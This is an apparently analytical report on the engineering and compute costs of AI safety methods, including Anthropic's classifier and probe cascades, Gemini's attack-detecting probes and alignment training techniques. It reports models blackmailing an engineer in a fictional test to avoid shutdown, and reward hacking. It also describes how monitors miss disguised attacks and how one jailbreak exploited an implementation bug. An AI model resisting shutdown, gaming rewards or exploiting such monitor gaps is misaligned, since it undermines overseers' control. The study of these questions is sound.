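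Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the prompt and everything written so far. It keeps its earlier calculations, so it doesn't have to reread the whole conversation each time. The change was easy to make because the existing input classifier worked well without special training when the team gave it the answers too. But a Haiku-sized model now had to read the answers, which a smaller model had done before, and the safeguard used 50% more compute.

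To reduce the cost, the team built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only doubtful cases to a more expensive one. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more compute but doesn't cause a refusal, so engineers can set that threshold low. Suppose that the first stage costs a fraction r of what the second stage costs per exchange, and passes on a share e of the traffic. Compared with running the second stage on everything, the cascade costs

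r + e

times as much. In the team's first cascade, r was about one third and e about one tenth, which gives 0.43. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so passing on fewer cases would have saved little. A large further saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

The cascade accounted for only part of the saving. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but the updated second-stage classifier alone had reduced the cost threefold. The updated classifier used a newer small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the team had also made the serving software more efficient.

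An activation probe needs very little extra compute as a first stage because it reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra compute. The probe in the newer system computes a weighted sum of the activations from every layer at the current token. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, that takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

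The team had to change the training to make the probe accurate enough. One odd token can produce a high score, so they trained on the average score over a sliding window of 16 tokens. They also had to deal with labels that applied to whole exchanges, because a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to raise its score during openings that also occur in innocent conversations. They gave token t the weight

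w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the averaged score at that token, the sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Tokens that the probe already scores as harmless then hardly count, so it can give a harmless opening a low score without penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily, which discourages false alarms. For live use, the team replaced the sliding window with a running average, because the software then has to remember only one number between tokens.

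In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the software combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

The system blocks the answer if the combined score is too high. That score still includes the probe's score because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic ran the system for a month as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real queries without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. With r close to zero and e at 0.055, the cascade formula gives about an eighth of the earlier 0.43, matching the eightfold saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

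### Which baseline the savings refer to

Cunningham and colleagues built and tested four systems, including their own version of the 2025 design.

| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
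| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reported 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the paper's own exchange classifier, which used half again as much compute as the 2025 design. Compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The vulnerability rates are less certain because testers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious vulnerabilities in the four systems.

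The size of the drop in refusal rates depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from the older design's published 0.38% to 0.05%, but the team's own version of that design refused only 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about a third. The newer system also refuses more queries than the cascade without a probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe was more likely than the other classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests, so scientists may face more of these refusals than other users.

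Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The same classifier would add a larger percentage on a model that uses less compute. If 3.5 units on the table's scale equal 1%, the older design's 100 units would have added about 29% on Opus 4, or anywhere from 14% to 43% given that the 1% is rounded. The classifiers that Anthropic deployed in May 2025 may have differed from the version in the table, but this calculation makes it more likely that the "moderate" overhead was substantial.

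### Engineers against compute

Tom's Hardware's figures put Anthropic's serving bill at about $4.8 billion a year, so a 23.7% overhead would cost $1.1 billion a year, compared with $48 million for 1%. (Both figures assume that the classifiers check all traffic, which they may not.)

The engineering cost is harder to estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors and credits 14 of them with building infrastructure for the probe and classifiers. If all 29 had worked on it full time for a year, at $1 million each, the work would have cost $29 million. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because some authors were managers or advisers and other engineers may have helped without being listed as authors.

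One year's running cost would be almost 40 times the engineering cost at the first generation's overhead, and less than twice the engineering cost at the second generation's. Spending $29 million to save about $1.1 billion a year is an easy decision for a company of Anthropic's size. But the saving is about 23% of the serving bill, so a small developer that spends less than about $130 million a year on serving would not recover the $29 million in the first year. It might have to choose between the expensive version that is easy to build and no classifier at all.

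The engineering also determines whether a monitor works. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its 2025 prototype, one report seemed to describe a jailbreak that worked on every test question. The classifier had flagged the answers, but an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues also found bugs that acted as jailbreaks, and concluded that a perfect classifier is useless if the software around it fails. A system that uses less compute but is more complicated has more places for such bugs.

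### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind had a similar reason to use probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They point out that checking every prompt with an equally capable language model could double the cost of serving. Their simplest probe computes

f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j,

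where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, x_j is the list of activations at token j in one of the model's middle layers, and w is a list of learned weights. The probe scores each token and takes the average.

Averaging fails on long prompts because harmless tokens dilute the signal. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +10, while every harmless token scores −1. If 100 harmless tokens surround the request, the average is 4.5, which would clearly raise an alarm. If the request is buried in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 the code would score alone. The long test prompts in the study averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in them.

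The team's MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

Here y_j is the list of activations after a small neural network transforms it, and each "head" h is a separate scorer with its own weights v_h. The probe takes the highest token score from each head and adds up those scores. Adding harmless code around a request can't lower the maximum, but each extra token is another chance of a false alarm, and MultiMax flagged almost 8% of long harmless prompts.

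The design the team selected for further tests takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest average. This is a compromise that lets a short suspicious passage stand out while reducing the effect of a single odd token. Anthropic's 16-token window deals with the same problem.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
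|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines results from nine tests, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe's weighted error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

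A cascade did slightly better still. It accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to Flash. Anthropic's system instead sends everything above the threshold to the second stage. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The cost fell more sharply than the number of prompts sent to Flash, probably because those prompts were shorter than average. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide and overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

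The probes handled disguised attacks less well. When another model had rewritten the attacks as innocent-looking stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. A cascade can't fully make up for this, because an attack that the probe confidently accepts never reaches Flash. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, describes the same trade-off in monitors generally, where nearly every saving in compute or delay brings a loss somewhere else. Part of the performance tax of a low-compute monitor may therefore be lower reliability, which compute figures don't include.

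### The engineering behind a cheap probe

The formula for a linear probe fits on one line, but the Gemini paper spends much more space on training and running one. Kramár and colleagues first ran the language model over their data and saved the activations to disk. They could then train probes on small machines rather than the large ones Gemini needs, and test them on ordinary processors. This made it practical to train each design from 100 random starting points and keep the best probe. It also helped AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's automated program-search system, try new designs.

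This arrangement failed for long prompts. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens were too large to fit in the training chips' memory, so the software had to keep moving data in and out. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The standard pipeline was also too slow, so the team wrote one that loaded data faster, wasted less space on padding and mixed the datasets so that no part of the training used only one kind of prompt. These changes made training stable and raised the use of the chips' capacity about fivefold.

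The team could mostly avoid that expense by putting effort into designing a better probe instead of into computing power and data pipelines. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts and came within 0.3 percentage points of the one trained on long prompts. The team still needed a distributed system to test the probes on long prompts, because those data didn't fit on one machine either.

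By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues recommend recomputing activations during training instead of storing them, because moving them out of a chip's fast memory took far longer than calculating them again. Recomputing also let them train several versions of a probe on the same fresh activations. Kramár and colleagues think the disagreement comes from the number of layers, since their probes use one layer and Anthropic's use many.

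A rough calculation supports this. In the model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, at two bytes per activation, one layer of activations for a million-token prompt takes up about 8 gigabytes, which is easy to keep on disk. All 46 layers take up 377 gigabytes for the same prompt. But Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe caught more jailbreaks when it used every layer. A developer that started with one layer and later wanted the extra accuracy might have to rebuild its training system, even though the formula would hardly change.

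Putting the probes into Gemini took yet more work. Kramár and colleagues thank a separate group at Google for adding probes to the production system, and name 15 people who worked on it. The paper has seven authors. Headcounts don't show how long anyone spent, but these suggest that the people who do integration work may not be among a paper's authors, which could be one reason papers leave out much of that work.

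### The balance changes with time

In early 2025 Anthropic had classifiers that used ordinary language models and were fairly simple to connect to Claude, but expensive to run. A year later it had a system with a small overhead that took more engineering work, because it needed access to Claude's activations, a specially trained probe, two thresholds and faster serving software. Anyone measuring the method in January 2025 would have found that the performance tax was nearly the whole cost, but by January 2026 the performance tax and the integration cost would have looked similar.

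This makes it harder to tell which cost caused a stall. Suppose a developer rejected Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 because they added 23.7% to its computing bill. The running cost would have been the immediate reason, but more engineering could have reduced it. If the developer lacked the engineers, a shortage of integration capacity would have been part of the cause. A high overhead in a research paper may reflect engineering that nobody has done yet, since a production system may need a lot of it to reach a low overhead.

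This trade isn't always possible. It worked for these monitors because the guarded model had already done most of the computation, and because nearly all traffic is harmless enough for a low-compute screen to clear. When a method such as DirectRefusal changes a model's weights and weakens its reasoning, engineers can't recover the lost ability in the same way. Some of the compute savings also came from better small models, which Anthropic would have developed anyway. A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so engineers will have to repeat part of the work for each new model.

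Neither company's record suggests that integration cost stopped it from adopting a method it wanted. Anthropic deployed classifiers while they were still expensive, and Google DeepMind put probes into production despite the complexity. Both are successes, though, and failed attempts are rarely published. These cases are better evidence that a company under strong pressure may deploy the version it can build quickly, pay for the extra compute, and assign engineers to reduce that compute later.

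OpenAI may be at the beginning of that process with a different monitor. According to *Exstill*, the company checks all tool use by its Astra model in products for signs of misalignment, and acknowledges that this takes significant compute. If the history of jailbreak classifiers is a guide, OpenAI has a strong financial reason to build something cheaper. That may be harder than it was for Anthropic, because a misaligned action can depend on a long series of steps that each look harmless, and a screen that uses less compute would have to detect the series before passing it on.

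## Training methods: whether fit with the pipeline predicts adoption

Anthropic could make its classifiers cheaper because they are separate from the model. A training method changes the model's weights, so the main burdens on the developer are engineering work and any ability the model loses. If integration cost decides which training methods developers use, we would expect them to adopt methods that fit their existing pipelines and not those that need new infrastructure. RLHF, the best-known training method, seems to contradict this.

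### RLHF and the work it needed

RLHF starts with human labellers, who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single score r. They fit it so that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model π to maximise the average value of

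r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the penalty for drifting from that copy. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

A company that had only ever pretrained models had almost none of the parts for this. Leike's estimates in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* were 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost and nine months of work, which later fell to about three. If each model after the first takes three months, the average over n models is

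3 + 6/n

months, or 4.5 months for a series of four. RLHF was therefore a much better bargain for a company that planned a series of models than for one that planned a single release.

Companies did the work because RLHF improved the product, which made its alignment tax negative. Leike thought most of OpenAI's customers would probably prefer InstructGPT to a base model of similar size, even if OpenAI spent a lot of extra inference compute on the base model. RLHF also stayed in use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary chat-based RLHF data made up the vast majority of what Anthropic used to make its Claude 4 models helpful, honest and harmless.

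RLHF shows that a high integration cost does not stop companies from adopting a method that earns them a lot. The narrower claim from earlier, that integration cost stops them from adopting methods that earn little, remains open. RLHF also changed which methods fit the pipeline well. Once a company has labellers, preference data and reinforcement-learning software, any later method that uses them is much easier to add.

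### What DPO removes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons as RLHF and aims at the same objective, but needs less machinery. It relies on a mathematical shortcut. The model that best satisfies the RLHF objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

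The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Engineers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the labellers' formula and minimise

−log σ(β log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]),

where y₁ is the answer that the labeller preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the frozen copy, and lowers that of the other. It needs no separate reward model. The model also doesn't have to generate answers during training, because the engineers work from a fixed file of pairs, much as they do in supervised fine-tuning.

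The usual algorithm for RLHF, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps four models in memory: the model being trained, a frozen copy of it, a reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect. DPO keeps only the first two, or just the first if engineers calculate the frozen copy's probabilities in advance. In a common set-up, each parameter takes about 16 bytes in a model being trained and two in a frozen one. If all the models are the same size, PPO trains two and freezes two, so it needs about 36 bytes per parameter, while DPO with both models in memory needs about 18. For a model with 7 billion parameters, PPO needs about 252 gigabytes and DPO about 126, not counting activations.

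DPO's advantage of needing fewer models has shrunk for some uses. Newer reinforcement-learning algorithms often leave out the value model, and tasks that a program can grade need no reward model. When both apply, reinforcement learning uses the same two models as DPO. DPO still avoids the system for generating attempts, which took Reflection a lot of work to build for Beam.

RLHF and DPO are close to a matched pair of methods that take different amounts of engineering work to integrate. The match is imperfect because DPO learns from answers collected earlier, which may differ from what the model would write now, so a developer can't assume that the two give equally good results.

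DPO is part of the recipe for OLMo 3, an open model from 2025. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) followed that recipe for their own models, using 270,000 preference pairs. They write that they chose a minimal open-source set-up to limit operational complexity and keep most of their compute for pretraining. This is a rare case of a team giving ease as its reason for choosing a method, although it was training models for research rather than for customers.

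It is unknown whether the leading companies use DPO in their closed models. DPO lets a small team avoid building a reinforcement learning system, but it saves the leading companies much less work because they need one anyway for coding and other long tasks. They therefore have less reason to use it. A method that saves one developer a lot of work can be an extra component for another, so its fit depends on the developer's pipeline.

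### Training on written principles

Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment both reuse the stages that RLHF established. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's researchers had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, and fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. They then had a model, rather than human labellers, compare pairs of answers against the principles, and used those comparisons to train the reward model for harmlessness. The method uses much the same software as RLHF and removes some of the work of managing labellers.

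Deliberative alignment is an OpenAI method for models that reason before they answer. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety rules and refers to those rules as it reasons. Engineers keep the good examples, delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the edited examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being given them. They then apply reinforcement learning, using a grader that has access to the rules.

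Tice and colleagues call both methods common at frontier labs. They cite the works in which Anthropic and OpenAI introduced the methods, which are better evidence that the two companies use the methods they invented than that other labs have adopted them. A project description from MATS, a research training programme, also links OpenAI's Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave) to deliberative alignment, and Anthropic's constitution to "character training". According to the description, nobody is sure how well models follow these documents when a user keeps up the pressure over a long conversation.

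Anthropic's recent experience shows that a method that only adds data can still take a lot of work. In 2025 its researchers found that Claude Opus 4 and other companies' models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy first. They generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its rate of misaligned behaviour, averaged over three such tests, fell only from 22% to 15%.

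The researchers then had the model write its answers with extra instructions in the prompts, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and defer to people on final decisions. They removed these instructions before training. The new answers explained more of the ethical reasoning, and training on the best set cut the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the data brought it to about 1%.

A quite different dataset, in which Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas, worked just as well with 3 million tokens, one twenty-eighth as many. The team produced it in six steps, with Claude drafting and revising the prompts, writing the answers, and then rewriting them using the relevant part of the constitution. When the team left out that final rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%. An engineer would have put both versions through the pipeline the same way, as a file of conversations for fine-tuning.

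For methods like these, F (the cost of building the method in) is small and E (the cost of evaluation) is large. Kutasov and colleagues write that trying many versions of a dataset was among the most important parts of the work, and that they mostly used supervised fine-tuning because it made this quick. The obvious version, a dataset of scenarios that resembled the test, gave misleadingly good results. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive that training.

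### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting requires even less new infrastructure. Reinforcement learning sometimes rewards a model for cheating, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, and a model that learns to do it can become misaligned in other ways. With inoculation prompting, engineers add a line to the training prompt that permits or requests the cheating, and remove the line when the model is deployed. They hope the model learns to cheat when asked and is less likely to become generally dishonest.

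The evidence is best for limiting that spread. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat under such prompts scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether synthetic documents could achieve the same result by teaching a model that reward hacking was compatible with being aligned. The model professed this belief even under hostile questioning, but the documents did not inoculate it. Two methods can therefore carry the same message and be about equally easy to add, yet only one may work.

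The prompts are less effective at stopping a model from learning to cheat in the first place. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of several remedies, found that the prompts gave modest protection and reduced performance somewhat, and that results varied widely between runs. Anthropic notes that an effective prompt can be hard to choose in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Engineers also have to know which bad behaviour to ask for. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), text worded like the inoculation prompt can later bring back the misaligned behaviour, even if that text means the opposite.

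Anthropic seems to use the method anyway. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, the company's risk reports describe using it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. This second-hand account is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own description of its constitutional training.

If the account is right, inoculation prompting illustrates how good fit with the pipeline lowers the amount of evidence a method needs. In the earlier example, weak evidence cut a method's expected gain to 8, so an integration cost of 10 blocked it. At an integration cost of 1, a developer should accept the same method. This may be why a partial remedy of one extra line can reach a production model.

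### Alignment pretraining

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including science fiction and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. Researchers have suggested that models may learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. Alignment pretraining adds documents in which AI systems behave well, to try to change what models learn.

Tice and colleagues, who work with the non-profit Geodesic Research, ran the first controlled study of the idea. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Each full run took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours. The models differed only in their training data about AI. The team trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They trained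 two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them in order to see whether the effect would carry over to them.

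| Base model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it is also easier, because nobody has to filter the whole training set.

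The team then gave the models identical post-training, on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. Models trained on the aligned documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. To test whether the documents could be added later, the team took a finished baseline model and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them from synthetic documents, before post-training. That model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. The paper calls this stage the final 1% of training, but one billion tokens out of 551 billion is nearer 0.2%. If computing time rises in proportion to the number of tokens, the extra stage took about 36 chip-hours, compared with 20,000 for a new run. It also used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

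#### Whether the loss is "minimal"

The paper describes the performance tax as minimal. Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell by two to four percentage points after post-training.

| Post-trained model | Average | MMLU (knowledge) | ARC Easy (science) | PIQA (everyday physics) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 49% | 53% | 85% | 66% | 35% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 45% | 51% | 74% | 55% | 30% |
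| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 47% | 47% | 83% | 58% | 37% |
| Aligned documents in the final stage only | 47% | 47% | 83% | 63% | 36% |

The model trained on the documents throughout lost 11 points on both ARC Easy and PIQA, which is more than "minimal" suggests. PIQA offers two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, and this model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. On Leike's conversion, with the same assumptions as before, the drop in its average from 49% to 45% is a tax of about 9%, close to the 10% he thought might be prohibitive. The tax is about 4% for the versions trained on the documents late, but their losses are also uneven, including six points on MMLU.

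Tice and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had tuned the web text to raise scores on several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower them. Some of the difference may also be chance, since they could not afford to repeat each run. But Reflection required that changes to Beam's pretraining not harm later evaluations, and a team with that rule would probably reject a method with an 11-point loss on two benchmarks until somebody had explained the loss.

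#### A test at OpenAI and a version at Anthropic

Staff at OpenAI tried Geodesic's documents on a more capable model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that might hide the effect of the documents.

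The documents caused no significant loss of capability on a science test and a programming test, but they also did little to improve alignment. On Geodesic's own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did about as well as the one trained on documents about aligned AI, and neither did worse than the model trained without such documents. On tests in which the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

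This supports a reader's objection to Geodesic's LessWrong post, *Alignment Pretraining*. The reader suggested that much of the effect might come from test questions that closely resembled the training documents. The textbook questions partly address this, but they had the same two-choice format. OpenAI's experiment was also limited to one set of documents and a modest number of tokens, and OpenAI remains interested in other versions.

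Anthropic got better results with documents it wrote for the purpose. Some discuss the constitution that describes how Claude should behave, and others are stories about AI systems that behave that way. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training used only environments aimed at harmlessness. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* objected that training for helpfulness or capability might have undone the improvement, and suspected that Claude's blackmail came from trying too hard to be helpful.

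Anthropic has applied the techniques in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Geodesic Research cites this work as an example of frontier labs using its techniques in production. Anthropic is unlikely to have adopted them directly from Geodesic, because it had already trained Opus 4.5 when Tice and colleagues used that model to write their test questions. *Claude is now alignment pretrained* traces the idea to a 2023 paper on using human preferences in pretraining, and the post's author had argued for it publicly for a couple of years. Commenters on the post also pointed out that Anthropic adds its documents after the main pretraining run, so "alignment midtrained" would be more accurate.

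That difference in timing is the best evidence here that integration cost matters. Geodesic reports that frontier labs told it that midtraining changes are easier to integrate than pretraining changes, which require a new model. It has since moved away from full pretraining runs. OpenAI's researchers focused on midtraining because such changes are "easier to derisk than pretraining interventions and therefore more likely to be adopted". An engineer can test a midtraining change on a copy of an existing base model and discard the copy if the change fails.

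The comparison between the two versions is imperfect because the later one also reduced performance less and needed far less compute. Still, the people involved cited ease of integration as a reason, and they had little to gain by inventing it.

### Debate

Debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, needs a different training structure. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's arguments. A judge, either a person or another model, picks a winner, and reinforcement learning rewards the winning copy. The researchers hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge could supervise answers the judge couldn't check alone.

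Suppose each side in a debate speaks three times and each speech is as long as an ordinary answer. One training example then needs six times as much generated text, and the speeches have to be generated one after another. In an asynchronous system such as Beam's, the weights might change between speeches, so the two sides could be different versions of the model. Reward normally rises as training works, but when a model debates its own copy, each side wins about half the time however good both become. The engineers would need another way to tell whether the debates were becoming more truthful.

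Leike wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developers would want AI-assisted evaluation once models did work that people struggled to assess, and that the infrastructure to do this well was still in development. Debate is one form of such evaluation, but no developer is known to train a production model with it.

Debate fits the pipeline poorly and so has a high integration cost, but it also faces two other obstacles. It is meant for questions that people can't judge unaided, and its commercial benefit is small for now because companies can still sell a great deal of work that customers or automatic tests can check. It also depends on the unproven assumption that honest arguments usually win, which is hard to establish on the questions debate is meant for. Any one of these three problems might be enough to prevent its adoption. The same may be true of imitative generalization,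 Buck's example of a complicated method.

A simpler form of debate would fit existing pipelines better. Many pipelines already use a model as a grader, so engineers could add a second model to criticise each answer before the grader scores it. Developers might adopt this part of debate long before they built the full method.

### Comparing the methods

The table sets out what is known about each method. "Unknown" means that there is no comparable measurement or confirmed use to report.

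| Method | Fit with an existing pipeline | Performance tax | Production use in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Poor at first: new codebase and labellers, according to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* | Negative for most uses, according to the same essay | Claude 4, according to Kutasov and colleagues |
| DPO | Good: Tice and colleagues chose a set-up with it to limit complexity | Unknown | OLMo 3, according to Tice and colleagues; unknown for leading closed models |
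| Constitutional AI | Good: Tice and colleagues class it as ordinary post-training | Unknown | Claude, in a newer form, according to Kutasov and colleagues |
| Deliberative alignment | Good: part of post-training, according to MATS | Unknown | OpenAI's models, according to MATS |
| Inoculation prompting | Good: changes only training prompts, according to Anthropic | Some loss, which varies widely, according to *Steering RL Training* | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* |
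| Aligned documents throughout pretraining | Poor: needs a new model, according to Geodesic Research | 4 points, according to Tice and colleagues | Unknown |
| Aligned documents added late | Good: easier to integrate, according to Geodesic Research | 2 points, according to Tice and colleagues; none significant, according to OpenAI | Claude since Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues |
| Debate | Poor: infrastructure for AI-assisted evaluation unfinished, according to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* | Unknown | Unknown |

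All five methods that fit the pipeline well have some known use, compared with one of the three that fit poorly. On this simple count, fit predicts adoption fairly well. The exception is RLHF, whose commercial benefit explains its adoption despite a poor fit.

The count makes the prediction look more accurate than it is, though, because these methods are well known partly through companies' use of them. Many safety datasets, such as DirectRefusal, would be just as easy to add but have no known production use. If the table included every such published dataset, good fit would look much less like a reason for adoption.

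Another possible explanation for adoption is that the method was invented inside the company. Anthropic uses constitutional AI and OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, both devised by their own staff. An inventor inside the company knows which stage the method has to fit and can argue for it in person, so a good fit may be a result of working there. Outsiders can get some of the same advantage. Geodesic Research has advisers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and designs its methods so that it can package them and hand them to a company. In a funding application, Geodesic said two likely ways it could fail were that its results might not hold up on larger models and more realistic tests, or that it might not coordinate with the labs and find its research out of date.

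The histories of these methods suggest that fit matters most when a company chooses which version of an idea to try. Researchers moved aligned documents from pretraining to midtraining before anyone had shown that the late version worked on a frontier model. After that, evidence that the method worked mattered more. OpenAI had a method that fit its pipeline and caused no significant loss of capability. Its main shortcoming was that it did not clearly improve alignment. Anthropic had a similar method that worked in its own tests, and put it into production.

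Kutasov and colleagues hope that other frontier labs can use similar techniques, but warn that they developed their methods around Anthropic's infrastructure, tests and constitution. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, offer a version less tied to one company, which trains a model on synthetic documents about its developer's rules before alignment fine-tuning. In their experiments, models given identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which rules the documents had described. OpenAI already has a Model Spec and has run a midtraining experiment of this kind, so it could test the method with little new engineering. If the method worked in OpenAI's test on the agent tasks where Geodesic's documents failed to improve results, and OpenAI still had not adopted it a year later, it would be hard to attribute the delay to poor fit or weak evidence.

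## The cost of showing that a method works and does no harm

OpenAI had to train three copies of its own model and put them through a long series of tests before it found that Geodesic's documents did little for the model. Geodesic's published results, from a much smaller model, had looked far better. This kind of training and testing makes up the evaluation burden, and a developer has to do it even for methods it ends up rejecting.

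### Why a paper's results are not enough

Refusal rates on a researcher's test data may not predict those on a production team's traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their classifier systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's real traffic, one system refused 0.073% of queries, almost twice the other's 0.038%. Some of that gap may come from differences in traffic between the weeks when Anthropic measured them.

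Real inputs also vary more than a typical test set. Kramár and colleagues found that the averaging linear probe for Gemini, which failed on very long prompts, also missed 63% of attacks that developed over several turns and 70% of those disguised with known jailbreaks, compared with 13.7% of short requests. Reporting only the result for short requests would have made the probe look fairly good.

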